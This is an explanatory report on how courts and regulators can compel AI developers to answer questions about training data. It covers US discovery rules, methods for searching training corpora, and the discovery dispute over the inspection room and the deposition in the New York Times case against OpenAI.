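# Can AI developers credibly answer court-ordered questions about what shaped a model?

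## What can courts and regulators ask about how a model was made, and what makes an answer credible?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Developers train these models on enormous quantities of text rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. Training sets billions of internal numbers, called weights, which determine what the model produces. So anyone who wants to know why a chatbot answered as it did soon has to ask about its training.

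Courts and regulators now use their legal powers to ask how models were made. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a demand containing 49 multipart requests. CIO Dive reported that the agency wanted, among other things, a detailed description of the data behind each of the company's language models since mid-2020, how OpenAI had obtained it and how it vetted its sources. In October 2026 the agency turned to safety incidents. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported demands to OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. Eleven days later, Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that the agency wanted Anthropic's executives to testify. Copyright owners have asked similar questions in lawsuits,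 most prominently against OpenAI.

Even under oath and in good faith, a company can give wrong answers about how it made a model. How well it can answer depends partly on how thoroughly the law requires it to search and partly on what evidence remains from training.

### How a language model is made, and what each stage leaves behind

A developer starts making a model by collecting web pages, books, computer code, licensed archives and, increasingly, text generated by other models. A web crawler normally logs the address and date of each page, and licensed material comes with a contract, but a dataset that an engineer downloaded years ago from a third party may have neither record.

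The developer then filters the data with software that strips out page formatting, removes duplicates and drops spam and other unwanted text. The remaining text is the training corpus, from which the developer draws training examples. The filtering code is usually kept in a version-control system, which stores every change with its date and author. Developers often keep neither the discarded documents nor the reason for discarding each one, because storage costs money and the next training run does not need them.

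Pretraining is the first and largest stage of learning. The training program splits the text into tokens, fragments of a few characters each, and feeds them to the model in batches. After each batch, it adjusts the weights slightly so that the model predicts the next token a little better. The law firm Sterne Kessler notes that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, while Meta's whole Facebook app had about 100 million lines of code. A pretraining run leaves behind its settings, charts of its progress and some checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, and often of the training program's state, at one point in training. Checkpoints are large, and developers commonly delete most of the intermediate ones. The software doesn't produce a readable list of which document the model was trained on at which step unless somebody sets it up to.

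Post-training covers the later stages of training, which shape the model's behaviour through examples and rewards. The developer first trains the model on sample conversations written by contractors or other models. Then it has the model produce many answers and rewards the ones that a human rater, a second model or an automatic check scores highly. The sample conversations remain as files, but the training program generates the model's answers in huge numbers during training, and a developer that kept only a sample of them cannot later say exactly what it rewarded.

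When a model is deployed, the developer or a business customer adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The prompt can quickly change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Keeping the prompt in version control gives the company an excellent record of it, but there may be no record if a product manager edits it through a web form. Many chatbots also search the web while they answer, so a bad sentence can come from a page that was not used in training.

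Practice differs between companies, but they usually preserve code and settings well and do a poor job of preserving the data in the form used to train the model.

### An invented case and its four questions

Suppose a man taking the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Taking both raises the risk of serious bleeding, but the chatbot tells him that a short course is fine. He bleeds internally and sues the developer in a US federal court. His lawyers find an old forum thread in which several people say they take both drugs without trouble. The chatbot's advice could have come from that thread, but it could also have come from almost any other stage of the chatbot's development, such as ratings by people who preferred reassuring answers or a system prompt instruction not to send people to a doctor too readily.

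His lawyers would want to ask:

1. **Membership.** Did the developer train the model on this thread?
2. **Processing.** How often did the model meet the thread, in what form, and at which stage?
3. **Cause.** Would the chatbot have given the same advice without the thread, or without the reward for reassuring answers?
4. **Decision.** Who at the company knew that the model gave unsafe advice about combining drugs, and what did they choose to do about it?

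A membership question is about the contents of files, so in principle someone can check them. A processing question is about what a software pipeline did, and the files alone may not settle it. For example, a filter may have removed half the posts from a thread in the raw collection, or the thread may have appeared forty times because other sites copied it. A causal question is about the model the developer would have got by training differently. That model does not exist, so no file contains the answer. Decision questions are about people, and the evidence for them is the kind normally used in litigation, such as messages, test reports and minutes.

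The FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI included questions about how extensively the company had reviewed the content of its training data, according to *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. It also covered the procedures for assessing safety before a product's launch, according to another law firm, Mintz (2023).

### The tools for compelling an answer

In discovery, each side of a lawsuit must answer the other's questions and hand over relevant evidence. The US federal rules on discovery date from 1937, according to U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, and courts have not made special ones for AI. Under the rules as printed in LexisNexis' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2025), a party can obtain anything that is relevant to a claim or defence, not privileged, and proportionate to the needs of the case. Courts judge proportionality by factors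 that include the amount at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit.

The injured man's lawyers could begin with interrogatories, which are written questions. They can ask 25 unless the court allows more, and the company has 30 days to answer each one separately and fully, under oath. If the answer is in the company's business records and finding it would take either side about the same amount of work, the company may hand over the records instead. A developer might like to hand over its training corpus this way, but the work probably wouldn't be equal, because the developer built the pipeline and the lawyers have never seen it.

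A request for admission asks the company to admit or deny a statement, such as that it trained the model on a particular forum thread. If the company does not respond within 30 days, the statement counts as admitted. An admission settles the point for that lawsuit unless the court lets the company withdraw it. The company may answer that it does not know only if it also states that it made a reasonable inquiry and that the information it has or can readily obtain is not enough to admit or deny the statement.

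The rule that governs document requests also lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic data, so a claimant's expert can search the training corpus directly and arguably run tests on the model. Sterne Kessler reports that parties in copyright cases have mostly adapted the arrangements software lawyers use for source code: a standalone computer in a secure room, note-taking but no direct copying, and often a guide to how the developer organized the data. Courts can restrict access further to protect trade secrets.

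A claimant can also take a corporate deposition, which is sworn testimony under Rule 30(b)(6) by a witness whom the company names and prepares to speak for it. The claimant lists the topics in advance. The witness must testify to what the organisation knows or can reasonably find out, even about work they had no part in, and the claimant can use the testimony against the company for any purpose. By default, the deposition is limited to one seven-hour day. For a training run that hundreds of engineers worked on over many months, the witness will mostly relay what a few colleagues remembered or looked up.

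A regulator can demand answers before any lawsuit. The U.S. Code's *§ 57b–1* lets the FTC issue a civil investigative demand to anyone who may have information relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice. The demand can require documents, physical things, written answers, oral testimony or any combination. The company must answer each question under oath or give its reasons for objecting, and someone responsible for the answers must swear that the company has submitted everything it has or knows. If the company refuses, the FTC must seek a court order, and disobeying that order is contempt. News reports such as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) use the word "subpoenas", but the FTC's overview of its powers (2025) says its consumer-protection bureau can use only civil investigative demands to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. The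 October 2026 papers were therefore probably such demands. Unlike a subpoena, which reaches only existing documents and testimony, a demand can require the company to write a new explanation.

In a lawsuit, a lawyer signs each discovery response to certify that it is proper to the best of the lawyer's knowledge "formed after a reasonable inquiry". If the company later learns that an answer was materially wrong or incomplete, it must correct it. An evasive answer is treated as a failure to answer. If a company defies a discovery order, the court can, under Rule 37, treat the disputed facts as proved, bar the company's evidence or enter judgment against it. Unless the other side shows good cause, a company can decline to search electronic sources that are not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or cost, which might well include old checkpoints in deep storage. A developer that makes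 a reasonable effort and answers candidly can comply with all these rules and still give a false answer.

### When the records are gone

Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has a preservation duty, which means it must stop deleting relevant evidence. Lawyers call a breach of this duty spoliation. In *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona defined spoliation as destroying or materially altering evidence, or otherwise failing to preserve it for another's use in litigation.

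Rule 37(e) covers electronic data that a company should have kept for litigation. It applies if the company lost the data by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the data can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The court must find that the company *intended* to deprive the other side of the data before it may presume that the data was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or end the case. *Rule 37(e)* (2015) recounts that several federal appeals courts had accepted negligence as enough for the adverse presumption before 2015. National Law Review's *Rule 37 in Action* (2025) describes a case, *Jones v. Riot Hospitality Group*, that ended in dismissal as a sanction.

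In the case of the man with the bleed, the developer breached no duty if it deleted its intermediate checkpoints in March to free up storage and had no reason to expect a claim until June. The duty to preserve evidence also does not require anyone to create a record. Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting To Define What “AI Discovery” Means* (2025) concludes from rulings on chatbot logs that preservation need only be targeted and reasonable, even after a lawsuit begins. Developers therefore seem able to lawfully delete the most useful evidence about a model's training before anyone knows it will matter.

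### Expert evidence about cause

Engineers can't look up the answer to a causal question, so it will usually fall to expert witnesses. The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) requires the side that calls an expert to show the judge that four things are more likely than not: the expertise will help the jury or judge, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reliably applies those methods to the case. The notes printed with the rule list the factors that the Supreme Court set out in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993): whether the technique is testable, whether it has gone through peer review, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. Judges also consider whether the expert has dealt with obvious alternative explanations and whether the gap between the data and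 the opinion is too wide.

An expert who blames the forum thread would thus have to address the raters, the system prompt, live web search and every other page with similar content. That is demanding, but the notes separate reliability from correctness, allow experts with contradictory conclusions to testify in the same case, and describe excluding expert testimony as the exception. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* traces the latest change partly to forensic experts who stated their conclusions with more certainty than their methods could support.

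If a developer hires an expert only to prepare for trial and never calls that person as a witness, the other side ordinarily cannot obtain the expert's findings through discovery unless there are exceptional circumstances. A developer could therefore commission a study of what caused the advice and withhold the result if it was unfavorable.

### England and the European Union

English disclosure centres on documents. In an ordinary claim, a party makes a reasonable search and lists the documents it relies on and those that hurt its own case or help the other side's. A named person signs a statement describing the extent of the search. In the specialist business courts, the judge can decide how broad the search should be for each issue. English procedure has no general equivalent of the corporate deposition, so apart from written requests for further information, most questioning happens at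 trial.

The EU has no common discovery stage, and national procedure governs most cases. For a claim like the invented one, the important exception is the new Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can obtain necessary and proportionate disclosure from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. Because the presumption does not depend on intent, it is in principle a stronger reason to keep records than Rule 37(e). It is unclear, though, how courts will treat evidence that a company no longer has.

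### What makes an answer credible

An answer about training is credible if it is true, complete enough for the question, stated with its error rate or limits, and checkable by an opponent. Giving the answer under oath does not by itself meet any of these conditions.

On the membership question, the answer "We found no copy of the thread" may be true but badly incomplete if the company searched only the web crawl and the thread was also in a purchased dataset. "We searched every dataset for exact matches of the first post" is a better answer because it shows that the search would have missed a reformatted copy. The claimant's expert can check that answer if they can run the same search, or plant a known text and see whether the search finds it. The check can happen in a secure room rather than in public, as long as the person doing it works for the other side.

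How complete an answer must be depends on what the question is for. Someone suing over copyright may need to know only that the developer copied a book. The injured man needs to know whether the thread got past the filters and into training, so it is not enough for the developer to confirm that the thread is in its collection. Because "used" can mean either collected or trained on, a careful questioner specifies the stage.

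"Yes, we trained on it" is far easier to support than "no, we did not". One file and one log entry can establish a yes, and the opponent can inspect both. A no is a claim about every dataset, every version and every altered copy, and it is only as good as the search behind it. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability, before any search, that the developer trained on the text, and *s* the probability that the search would find it if so. Assuming that the search raises no false alarms, the probability that the developer trained on the text even though the search found nothing is

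*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose that, before the search, there is a 50% chance that the developer trained on the thread. Suppose also that, if it did, there is an 80% chance that the thread is in the data the company searched, and a 90% chance that the search would find it there. Then *s* is 0.72, and if the search finds nothing, there is still about a 22% chance that the developer trained on the thread. Reducing that chance to 1% would require an *s* of about 0.99.

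US evidence law similarly limits what a missing record can prove. Under Rule 44(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a statement that a "diligent search of designated records" found no entry can help prove that an official record contains none. For a private company's files, the federal evidence rules allow a missing entry as proof that something did not happen only if the company regularly kept records of that kind, and the opponent can still challenge the records' trustworthiness. A developer that never logged which datasets went into a training run therefore cannot use the absence of an entry to prove that a dataset was not used.

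## Can a developer find out whether a particular text was in the training data?

A developer that never logged its datasets can still search them if it kept them. Nobody can read through trillions of tokens, and Sterne Kessler points out that a company cannot simply hand over that much text in a form people could review. It is more practical to build an index, which takes days but then cuts most searches to seconds or less.

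### Exact words

In the warfarin case, an engineer might pick a distinctive sentence from the forum thread and search the corpus for every exact match. The usual index for this is a suffix array. To build one, the software treats the corpus as a single long string and sorts all the positions in it alphabetically by the text that begins there. In the toy string "aabaca", counting positions from 0, the sorted order is 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4, because "a" comes before "aabaca", which comes before "abaca", and so on. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the software can find the first and last by repeatedly halving the list, much as people look up a word in a dictionary. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, each search takes about 40 halvings.

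In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) indexed 1.4 trillion tokens this way in about two days on one large machine. Counting a phrase then took less than 20 milliseconds on average. Their index is several times larger than the text, but in *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a compressed design that reduced it to 44% of the text's size. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine, and estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, the non-profit web archive from which many developers start, would take 1,200 machine-days, which can be split across many machines. Compression makes searches slower, up to 25 seconds for a 1,000-character string in their largest dataset.

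The engineer has to choose the phrase carefully, because short phrases match something in almost any large corpus. *Infini-gram* compared human-written documents with a corpus after removing overlapping documents from the corpus, and found that the six tokens before a typical point in the text still occurred somewhere in it. A match on "I take both with no problem" therefore doesn't show that the text was in the training data, while a match on a 30-word sentence with a typing error is close to conclusive.

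An exact search misses a long phrase if even one character differs. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counted set phrases in open corpora and had to search for each one with a capital and a lowercase first letter, and with straight and curly apostrophes. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) found "olympics gold medalist" 838 times in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, and "olympic gold medalist" 95,816 times.

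Their tool also finds phrases in which a few words differ, and it completes 95% of searches within 0.28 seconds. They used it to look for leaked questions from seven AI benchmarks. Exact matching of ten-token snippets flagged 338 of 2,564 questions. The looser search flagged 36 more, and the researchers confirmed 29 of those by reading them. Exact search therefore found most of what either method found, which is reassuring for text copied without disguise. Neither method would catch heavy rewording. The tool compares text word by word, so it can't match even "U.S." with "United States".

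### From an answer back to the corpus

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, publishes its Olmo language models together with their training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the public tool Ai2 runs for searching that data. The tool finds the longest runs of words in a chatbot's answer that also appear in the training data, keeps the rarest ones, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks those documents by relevance to the conversation.

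For one OLMo 2 model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, from pretraining through post-training. It took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer on 98 test conversations, using a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast disk. Ai2 has since connected it to the next generation of models, according to its announcement, *Olmo 3* (2025). The method does not require a public corpus, so the developer of a closed model could run the same tool internally.

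The injured man's expert could paste in the chatbot's advice and see where its wording occurs. The tool's makers warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the answer. The tool can also miss reworded sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method because each renamed variable broke the match.

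### Near-copies and web addresses

Developers already look for near-copies when they remove duplicates, and the standard method is MinHash. The software cuts each document into overlapping runs of a few words, called shingles. With three-word shingles, "I take both without trouble" becomes "I take both", "take both without" and "both without trouble". The similarity of documents *A* and *B* is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

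*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so the software gives each document a short signature. A hash function turns each shingle into an effectively random number, and the software keeps the smallest. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability *J*. Repeating this with, say, 64 hash functions gives 64 numbers per document. The software splits them into *b* bands of *r* numbers and compares only documents that agree on at least one whole band, which happens with probability

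1 − (1 − *J*<sup>*r*</sup>)<sup>*b*</sup>.

This works at scale. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) ran it over tens of billions of documents in a single pass. How much it misses depends on the settings. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) used eight bands of eight on a corpus of old Polish texts. With those settings, a pair with a similarity of 0.9 gets compared 99% of the time, a pair at 0.8 only 77% of the time, and a pair at 0.5 about 3% of the time. With the 16 bands of four in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a pair at 0.5 gets compared about 64% of the time, but the software has many more pairs to check.

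These settings are better suited to cleaning training data than to finding a particular text for a court. If scanning software misreads one word in 20, a scanned and a clean copy of the same book have a similarity of about 0.63 on five-word shingles, and eight bands of eight would catch the pair less than one time in five. Quotations are even harder to catch. If a health site copies the whole 300-word thread into a 3,000-word article, *J* is only about 0.1, and even the *SomaliWeb v1* settings would flag the pair only about once in 600 tries. An engineer looking for the thread should instead measure containment, the share of the thread's shingles that occur in the other document. *Wieszcz-XIX* reports such a test, run after duplicates were removed, in which about 6% of the sampled documents were still at least half contained in the training text.

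To help find paraphrases, software can convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. In *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) added reworded and exact copies of 1,000 exam questions to a model's training examples. The rewordings raised their similarity measure, and the planted questions stood out clearly when an exact copy was also present. They also used embeddings to search 3.5 billion segments of a pretraining corpus. A person needs to read the matches, since two passages can be similar just because both are about warfarin, for example.

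A developer that kept web addresses throughout its pipeline can search by address and list everything from the forum's domain almost at once. The list will omit copies on other sites, though, and deduplication can leave the developer with only such a copy. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes keeping the most recently crawled page from each cluster of near-identical web pages. *K2-V2* (2025), about another open model, also describes preferring newer documents, and curated sources over Common Crawl. If another site copied the thread last year, the developer may have deleted the forum's page and trained on the copy.

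Searching for an author's name can also miss texts that were in the training data. In the New York copyright litigation, OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) explains that the company's scripts extract the useful text from each web page and may omit details such as the byline.

### In the corpus, but not used in training

A hit shows only that a text is in the files somebody searched. *Olmo 3* gives an unusually full account of what happened to its web pages between crawling and training:

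| Stage | Web documents |
|---|---|
| Collected from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After filters for spam, length, language and so on | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

At most one in 80 crawled pages reached the training mix. The share of distinct texts that did is higher, because many of the deleted pages were extra copies, but finding a text in the raw crawl is still weak evidence that the model was trained on it. A page can also reach the mix without the relevant paragraph, because removing repeated passages cut 14% of the remaining text, although at least one copy of each passage stayed in the data.

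Developers remove some pages from training data for reasons unrelated to quality. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter meant to keep test questions out of training, which removed any document containing at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in a test item. Such a filter could remove a page that reproduced a medical exam question about warfarin.

Sampling weights then determine how often the model trains on the remaining text. Ai2's pool held 137 billion tokens of computer code and the final mix held 409 billion, so the model trained on each piece of code about three times on average. For web pages, the mix was little more than half the size of the pool. Developers often train on small corpora several times. *Manacá-1B* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese model, was trained for about 42 billion tokens on a corpus of 20 billion, or about two passes through the corpus.

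A training run can also end before the model has seen the whole corpus. Ai2 prepared 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining and planned a full pass for both sizes of Olmo 3, but it stopped the larger model at 5.5 trillion. That model's pretraining therefore left out about 7% of the mix, so the correct answer about a document can differ between two models with the same corpus. *SwaFlow* (2026) used the same mix but trained for 2 trillion tokens, about a third of the total. It also skipped one of the deletions in Ai2's recipe, so its text was slightly different.

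Ai2 is one of the most open developers, but even its published training mixes are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled. They list a document if the model trained on at least one token of it.

Post-training data can include a text as an example of what *not* to write. Developers often train on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and push the model towards the chosen one. *Who Put the I in AI?* counts phrases in both chosen and rejected answers, and notes that the totals show only that a phrase is present. If the thread's advice appears among the rejected answers, training pushed the model away from it.

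### Text that arrives without its source

Suppose a newsletter quotes two posts from the warfarin thread, a Spanish site translates the thread, and a data vendor includes it in a bundle of medical questions and answers, with usernames and web addresses removed. An exact search finds the newsletter, and probably the vendor's copy if the vendor didn't change the wording. The developer's contract names only the vendor, so searching its licences for the forum's name finds nothing. To find the translation, the engineer has to translate the thread and search again, or use embeddings that work across languages. News agencies also syndicate articles to many papers, so a publisher's text can be in the corpus many times even if the developer never crawled the publisher's site.

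Text written by another model is the hardest to trace. Suppose a developer trains a new model on 100,000 sample conversations about medicines, written by an older model that had trained on the thread. The conversations may repeat the thread's advice in entirely new words, so that no sentence matches. The developer can then truthfully say that the thread isn't in the newer model's corpus, although its content is. Tracing the advice further would require the older model's training data, which may belong to another company.

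A text can affect a model that never trained on it. Ai2 trained a small classifier to score web pages for quality, using examples of good text that included ELI5, a set of questions and answers from an online forum. Those posts helped determine which pages went into the training data.

### What a search that finds nothing proves

Suppose a developer has 5 billion documents and no index. It checks 100,000 of them, chosen at random, against the claimant's works and finds no match. If a fraction *q* of the corpus belonged to the claimant, the chance of finding no match would be (1 − *q*)<sup>100,000</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 3 in 100,000, so the 95% upper bound on the claimant's share is about 150,000 documents.

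A company could truthfully testify that it had checked a sample of 100,000 documents and found nothing, even if its corpus contained a newspaper's archive. If 1,000 of the claimant's documents were in the corpus, the sample would miss all of them 98% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding one particular document, such as a forum thread, the developer would have to sample 95% of the corpus.

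A full indexed search removes this problem because it covers every document in the indexed files, so a count of zero means the exact string is not in them. The search can still miss text in datasets that nobody indexed and text that somebody altered. If the index covers 99% of the relevant data and the engineer tries enough variants to catch 95% of the altered copies, the 22% chance left over in the earlier calculation falls to about 6%.

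The developer can use random sampling to measure how often its search misses altered copies, although sampling is a poor way to find a particular document. The claimant's expert could pick 300 ordinary documents at random, alter them in the ways the pipeline or a copying website might, and plant them in a test copy of the corpus. If the search finds all 300, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 1% for those kinds of alteration. This test won't reveal a forgotten dataset. Finding one requires comparing the index with purchase records, storage inventories and the training code.

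Even with a perfect search of the training data, the answer depends on what counts as the same text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word when given the first half. After they deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained again from scratch, the new models could still complete about 40% of them. In some cases near-copies or shorter fragments had stayed in the data, and in others the passage was predictable, like a counting sequence. When they deleted partial matches as well, the figure fell to about 1%. A developer who answers "no" should therefore state how much overlap would have counted as a "yes".

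### What an intact corpus can answer, and at what cost

A developer with an intact corpus can say whether a passage appears in it word for word, how many times and in which datasets. It can also report near-copies down to a stated level of overlap. The machine time is cheap. If a suitable machine rents for $10 to $15 an hour, the two days *Infini-gram* needed to index 1.4 trillion tokens would cost less than $1,000 before storage, and indexing all of Common Crawl would cost roughly $300,000 to $430,000. Labor probably costs more, since someone has to track down every dataset, choose which variants of the passage to search for and read the matches.

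Sterne Kessler notes that defendants can use the size of their training data to argue that a request is disproportionate. That argument looks weak for exact search, given these figures. It is stronger for paraphrases and translations, because the developer has to compute embeddings for billions of passages and experts have to judge the results.

A developer needs more than the final corpus to answer questions about how it processed the data. If it kept the data from each stage, an engineer can find the stage that removed the thread. If it kept only the raw data, it can rerun the filters, as long as it still has the same versions of the code, settings and blocklists. It is harder to establish whether the model was trained on the thread. Suppose the pool held three copies and the developer drew half of the pool at random for a single pass. The chance that it drew none of the copies is one in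 eight, and only a log of the data order, or the sampled data itself, would show whether any copy was used.

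## What happened when courts asked AI companies what they had trained on?

Copyright owners have pressed OpenAI hardest on the membership question, in a federal court in New York. The New York Times sued on 27 December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. Other publishers and several groups of authors brought similar cases, and the court has handled many of them together since 2025. District Judge Sidney Stein presides. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang supervises discovery, and Stein can set aside her orders only if they are clearly erroneous or contrary to law.

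Much of the public account comes from a motion for sanctions that the publishers filed in July 2026. Their conclusions remain allegations, but the letters, transcripts and court orders they quote are better evidence.

### The question and the first answer

The Times sent OpenAI its first document requests on 23 February 2024. According to a motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers now suing together, the newspaper asked for documents about the use of its content in training, documents showing how much of that content was in the training datasets and in what form, and a list of every data sample in those datasets. OpenAI offered to let the newspaper inspect the pretraining data for ChatGPT that it could locate through a reasonable search. OpenAI didn't mention post-training data in the offer.

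The authors suing OpenAI used requests for admission to ask both whether each of their works was in the company's training dataset and whether the company had used it to train its GPT models. When they did not get what they wanted, they asked the court to compel answers.

At a hearing on 12 September 2024, OpenAI told Wang that it did "not currently have tools to search" the datasets "efficiently". It added that a search would take both the plaintiffs and OpenAI a very long time.

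Whether that was true depends partly on the word "currently", because a company with no search index may still be able to build one in days. OpenAI would have had to find and assemble its old datasets first, which may well have taken longer than indexing them. Still, newspaper articles are close to the easiest case for exact search, because they are long, distinctive and published under known web addresses. All of this work looks like it would have taken weeks of engineering at most.

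Wang questioned why it would be more efficient for the plaintiffs to run the searches themselves, but she ordered the supervised inspection OpenAI had proposed.

### The inspection room

The inspection took place in a single room in San Francisco, on laptops that OpenAI provided. The parties called it the sandbox. The lawyers for the Times and the Daily News group had no offices in the city, so they and their experts flew in.

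In early November 2024 the publishers complained to the court of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said OpenAI had declined to install some of the software they had supplied in advance and had shut down searches in progress. On 20 November they reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased all of the publishers' programs and search results from one of the virtual machines set aside for the inspection.

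OpenAI disputes this account in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, its running page on the case. The company says the Times asked for a change to one machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the plaintiffs were wrongly using to store their searches. OpenAI maintains that no actual data was lost and that the Times only needed to run the searches again.

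The two accounts are closer than they seem. The publishers complained of losing their own searches, not the training data, and OpenAI accepts that its change disrupted the place where those searches were stored. They disagree about who was at fault and how much the loss mattered. Its importance depends on whether rerunning a search takes seconds or takes days in a room on the other side of the country. Either way, the claimants' evidence was stored on a machine that the defendant administered, apparently without a backup.

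The publishers say they then spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run on their behalf, which was roughly what they had originally wanted.

### A witness who had not prepared

The publishers came to suspect that OpenAI had already done some of this searching for its own purposes. In June 2024, OpenAI sent them a list of search terms that included "Giraffe". Project Giraffe was an internal effort to stop the company's models from reproducing training text word for word, which the lawyers in the case call regurgitation.

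In February 2025 the publishers wrote to OpenAI about datasets mentioned in the project's files. OpenAI answered in March that it had no existing tool to search for the publishers' intellectual property. In June, nine months after the September hearing, it handed over some of the datasets, which the News Plaintiffs describe as the results of searches for their content in the training data. The publishers could not tell what each file had been for, so they asked for a corporate deposition.

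OpenAI named John Vincent Monaco, an employee who had worked on the project, to testify, and he was deposed on 27 January 2026. After reviewing the transcript and video, the court found on 7 April that Monaco "was not sufficiently prepared" and that repeated objections by OpenAI's lawyer, followed by evasive answers, had obstructed the questioning (Wang, 2026, *Opinion & Order re: Monaco Deposition*).

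Monaco estimated that he had spent two to five hours preparing for three topics. He had read source code, meeting notes, part of a colleague's testimony and a few other documents, and had spoken only to lawyers. He could name only a few of the people who had worked on the project. He could not determine whether the publishers' content was in the filter that OpenAI used to block regurgitation. Wang counted at least 18 answers in which Monaco could not say "offhand", more than 40 uses of "don't know", and more than 200 objections by counsel.

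A lawyer asked how many times OpenAI had run a certain procedure, whose name is redacted. Monaco replied that he wasn't sure any single person knew, although the people who had run it might remember their own work. That could well be true of a large engineering project, and more preparation might not have helped him answer. If nobody logged the runs, a witness could interview many colleagues and still not reach a reliable total.

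Wang explained that if a properly prepared witness still doesn't know the answer, the company may be bound by that ignorance. If the company sends an unprepared witness, the court can order more testimony or impose sanctions, though sanctions require "egregious" failings, not just a lack of detail on some points. She approved the further three and a half hours of testimony that the parties had already agreed to, and left open the possibility of another two and a half at OpenAI's expense. She postponed any decision on sanctions because she expected the second session to fix the problem, but warned that she might later recommend treating certain answers as admissions by OpenAI.

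### The second deposition

Monaco testified again on 8 April 2026, the day after the ruling and about six weeks after the period for gathering facts had ended. The sanctions motion relies largely on that testimony, most of which is redacted in the public version. The motion opens with a table that sets three of OpenAI's earlier statements to the court beside his testimony. The statements from September 2024 and May 2025 are public, but the February 2026 statement and all of the testimony in the table are redacted.

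Most of what remains readable is the publishers' description. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI had built tools to search its training datasets for their content. They say it then kept only the Times text that a model was likely to reproduce and used it in a filter on ChatGPT's output. They contend that OpenAI already had the necessary tools when they sued, and that its September 2024 statement was therefore false. They also allege that Monaco and at least one of OpenAI's outside lawyers knew about the searches while the company was denying it could do them.

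If the testimony supports all of this, OpenAI misled the court on the central membership question for almost two years. A less damaging possibility is that an engineer had written a script that pulled every page with a nytimes.com address out of one dataset. The script would have given the Times much of what it wanted, and OpenAI should probably have disclosed it. But it could not have searched all the training data, so a lawyer who asked the engineers "can we search the corpus?" might have received an honest no. Choosing between these readings requires knowing which datasets the tools covered, whether they matched addresses or text, and when OpenAI ran them, and much of that detail is redacted.

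### The sanctions motion and OpenAI's reply

The publishers filed their motion on 9 July 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organisations accused OpenAI of withholding evidence and acting in bad faith. They want the court to do the following:

- bar OpenAI from relying on a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations
- find that ChatGPT's logs show "substantial and systematic" use and reproduction of their work
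- forbid OpenAI to argue otherwise, and instruct the jury accordingly
- award them legal and expert fees, including the cost of the inspection room.

None of the findings the publishers ask for concerns training. They use the alleged falsehood about searching the training data mainly to justify the fees. That may be because they eventually got enough from the training data to make their case, but believe some of the missing conversation logs are gone for good.

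OpenAI replied in mid-August, accusing the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. Mealey’s *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued the publishers had based their request for sanctions on routine discovery practices and a mischaracterisation of events.

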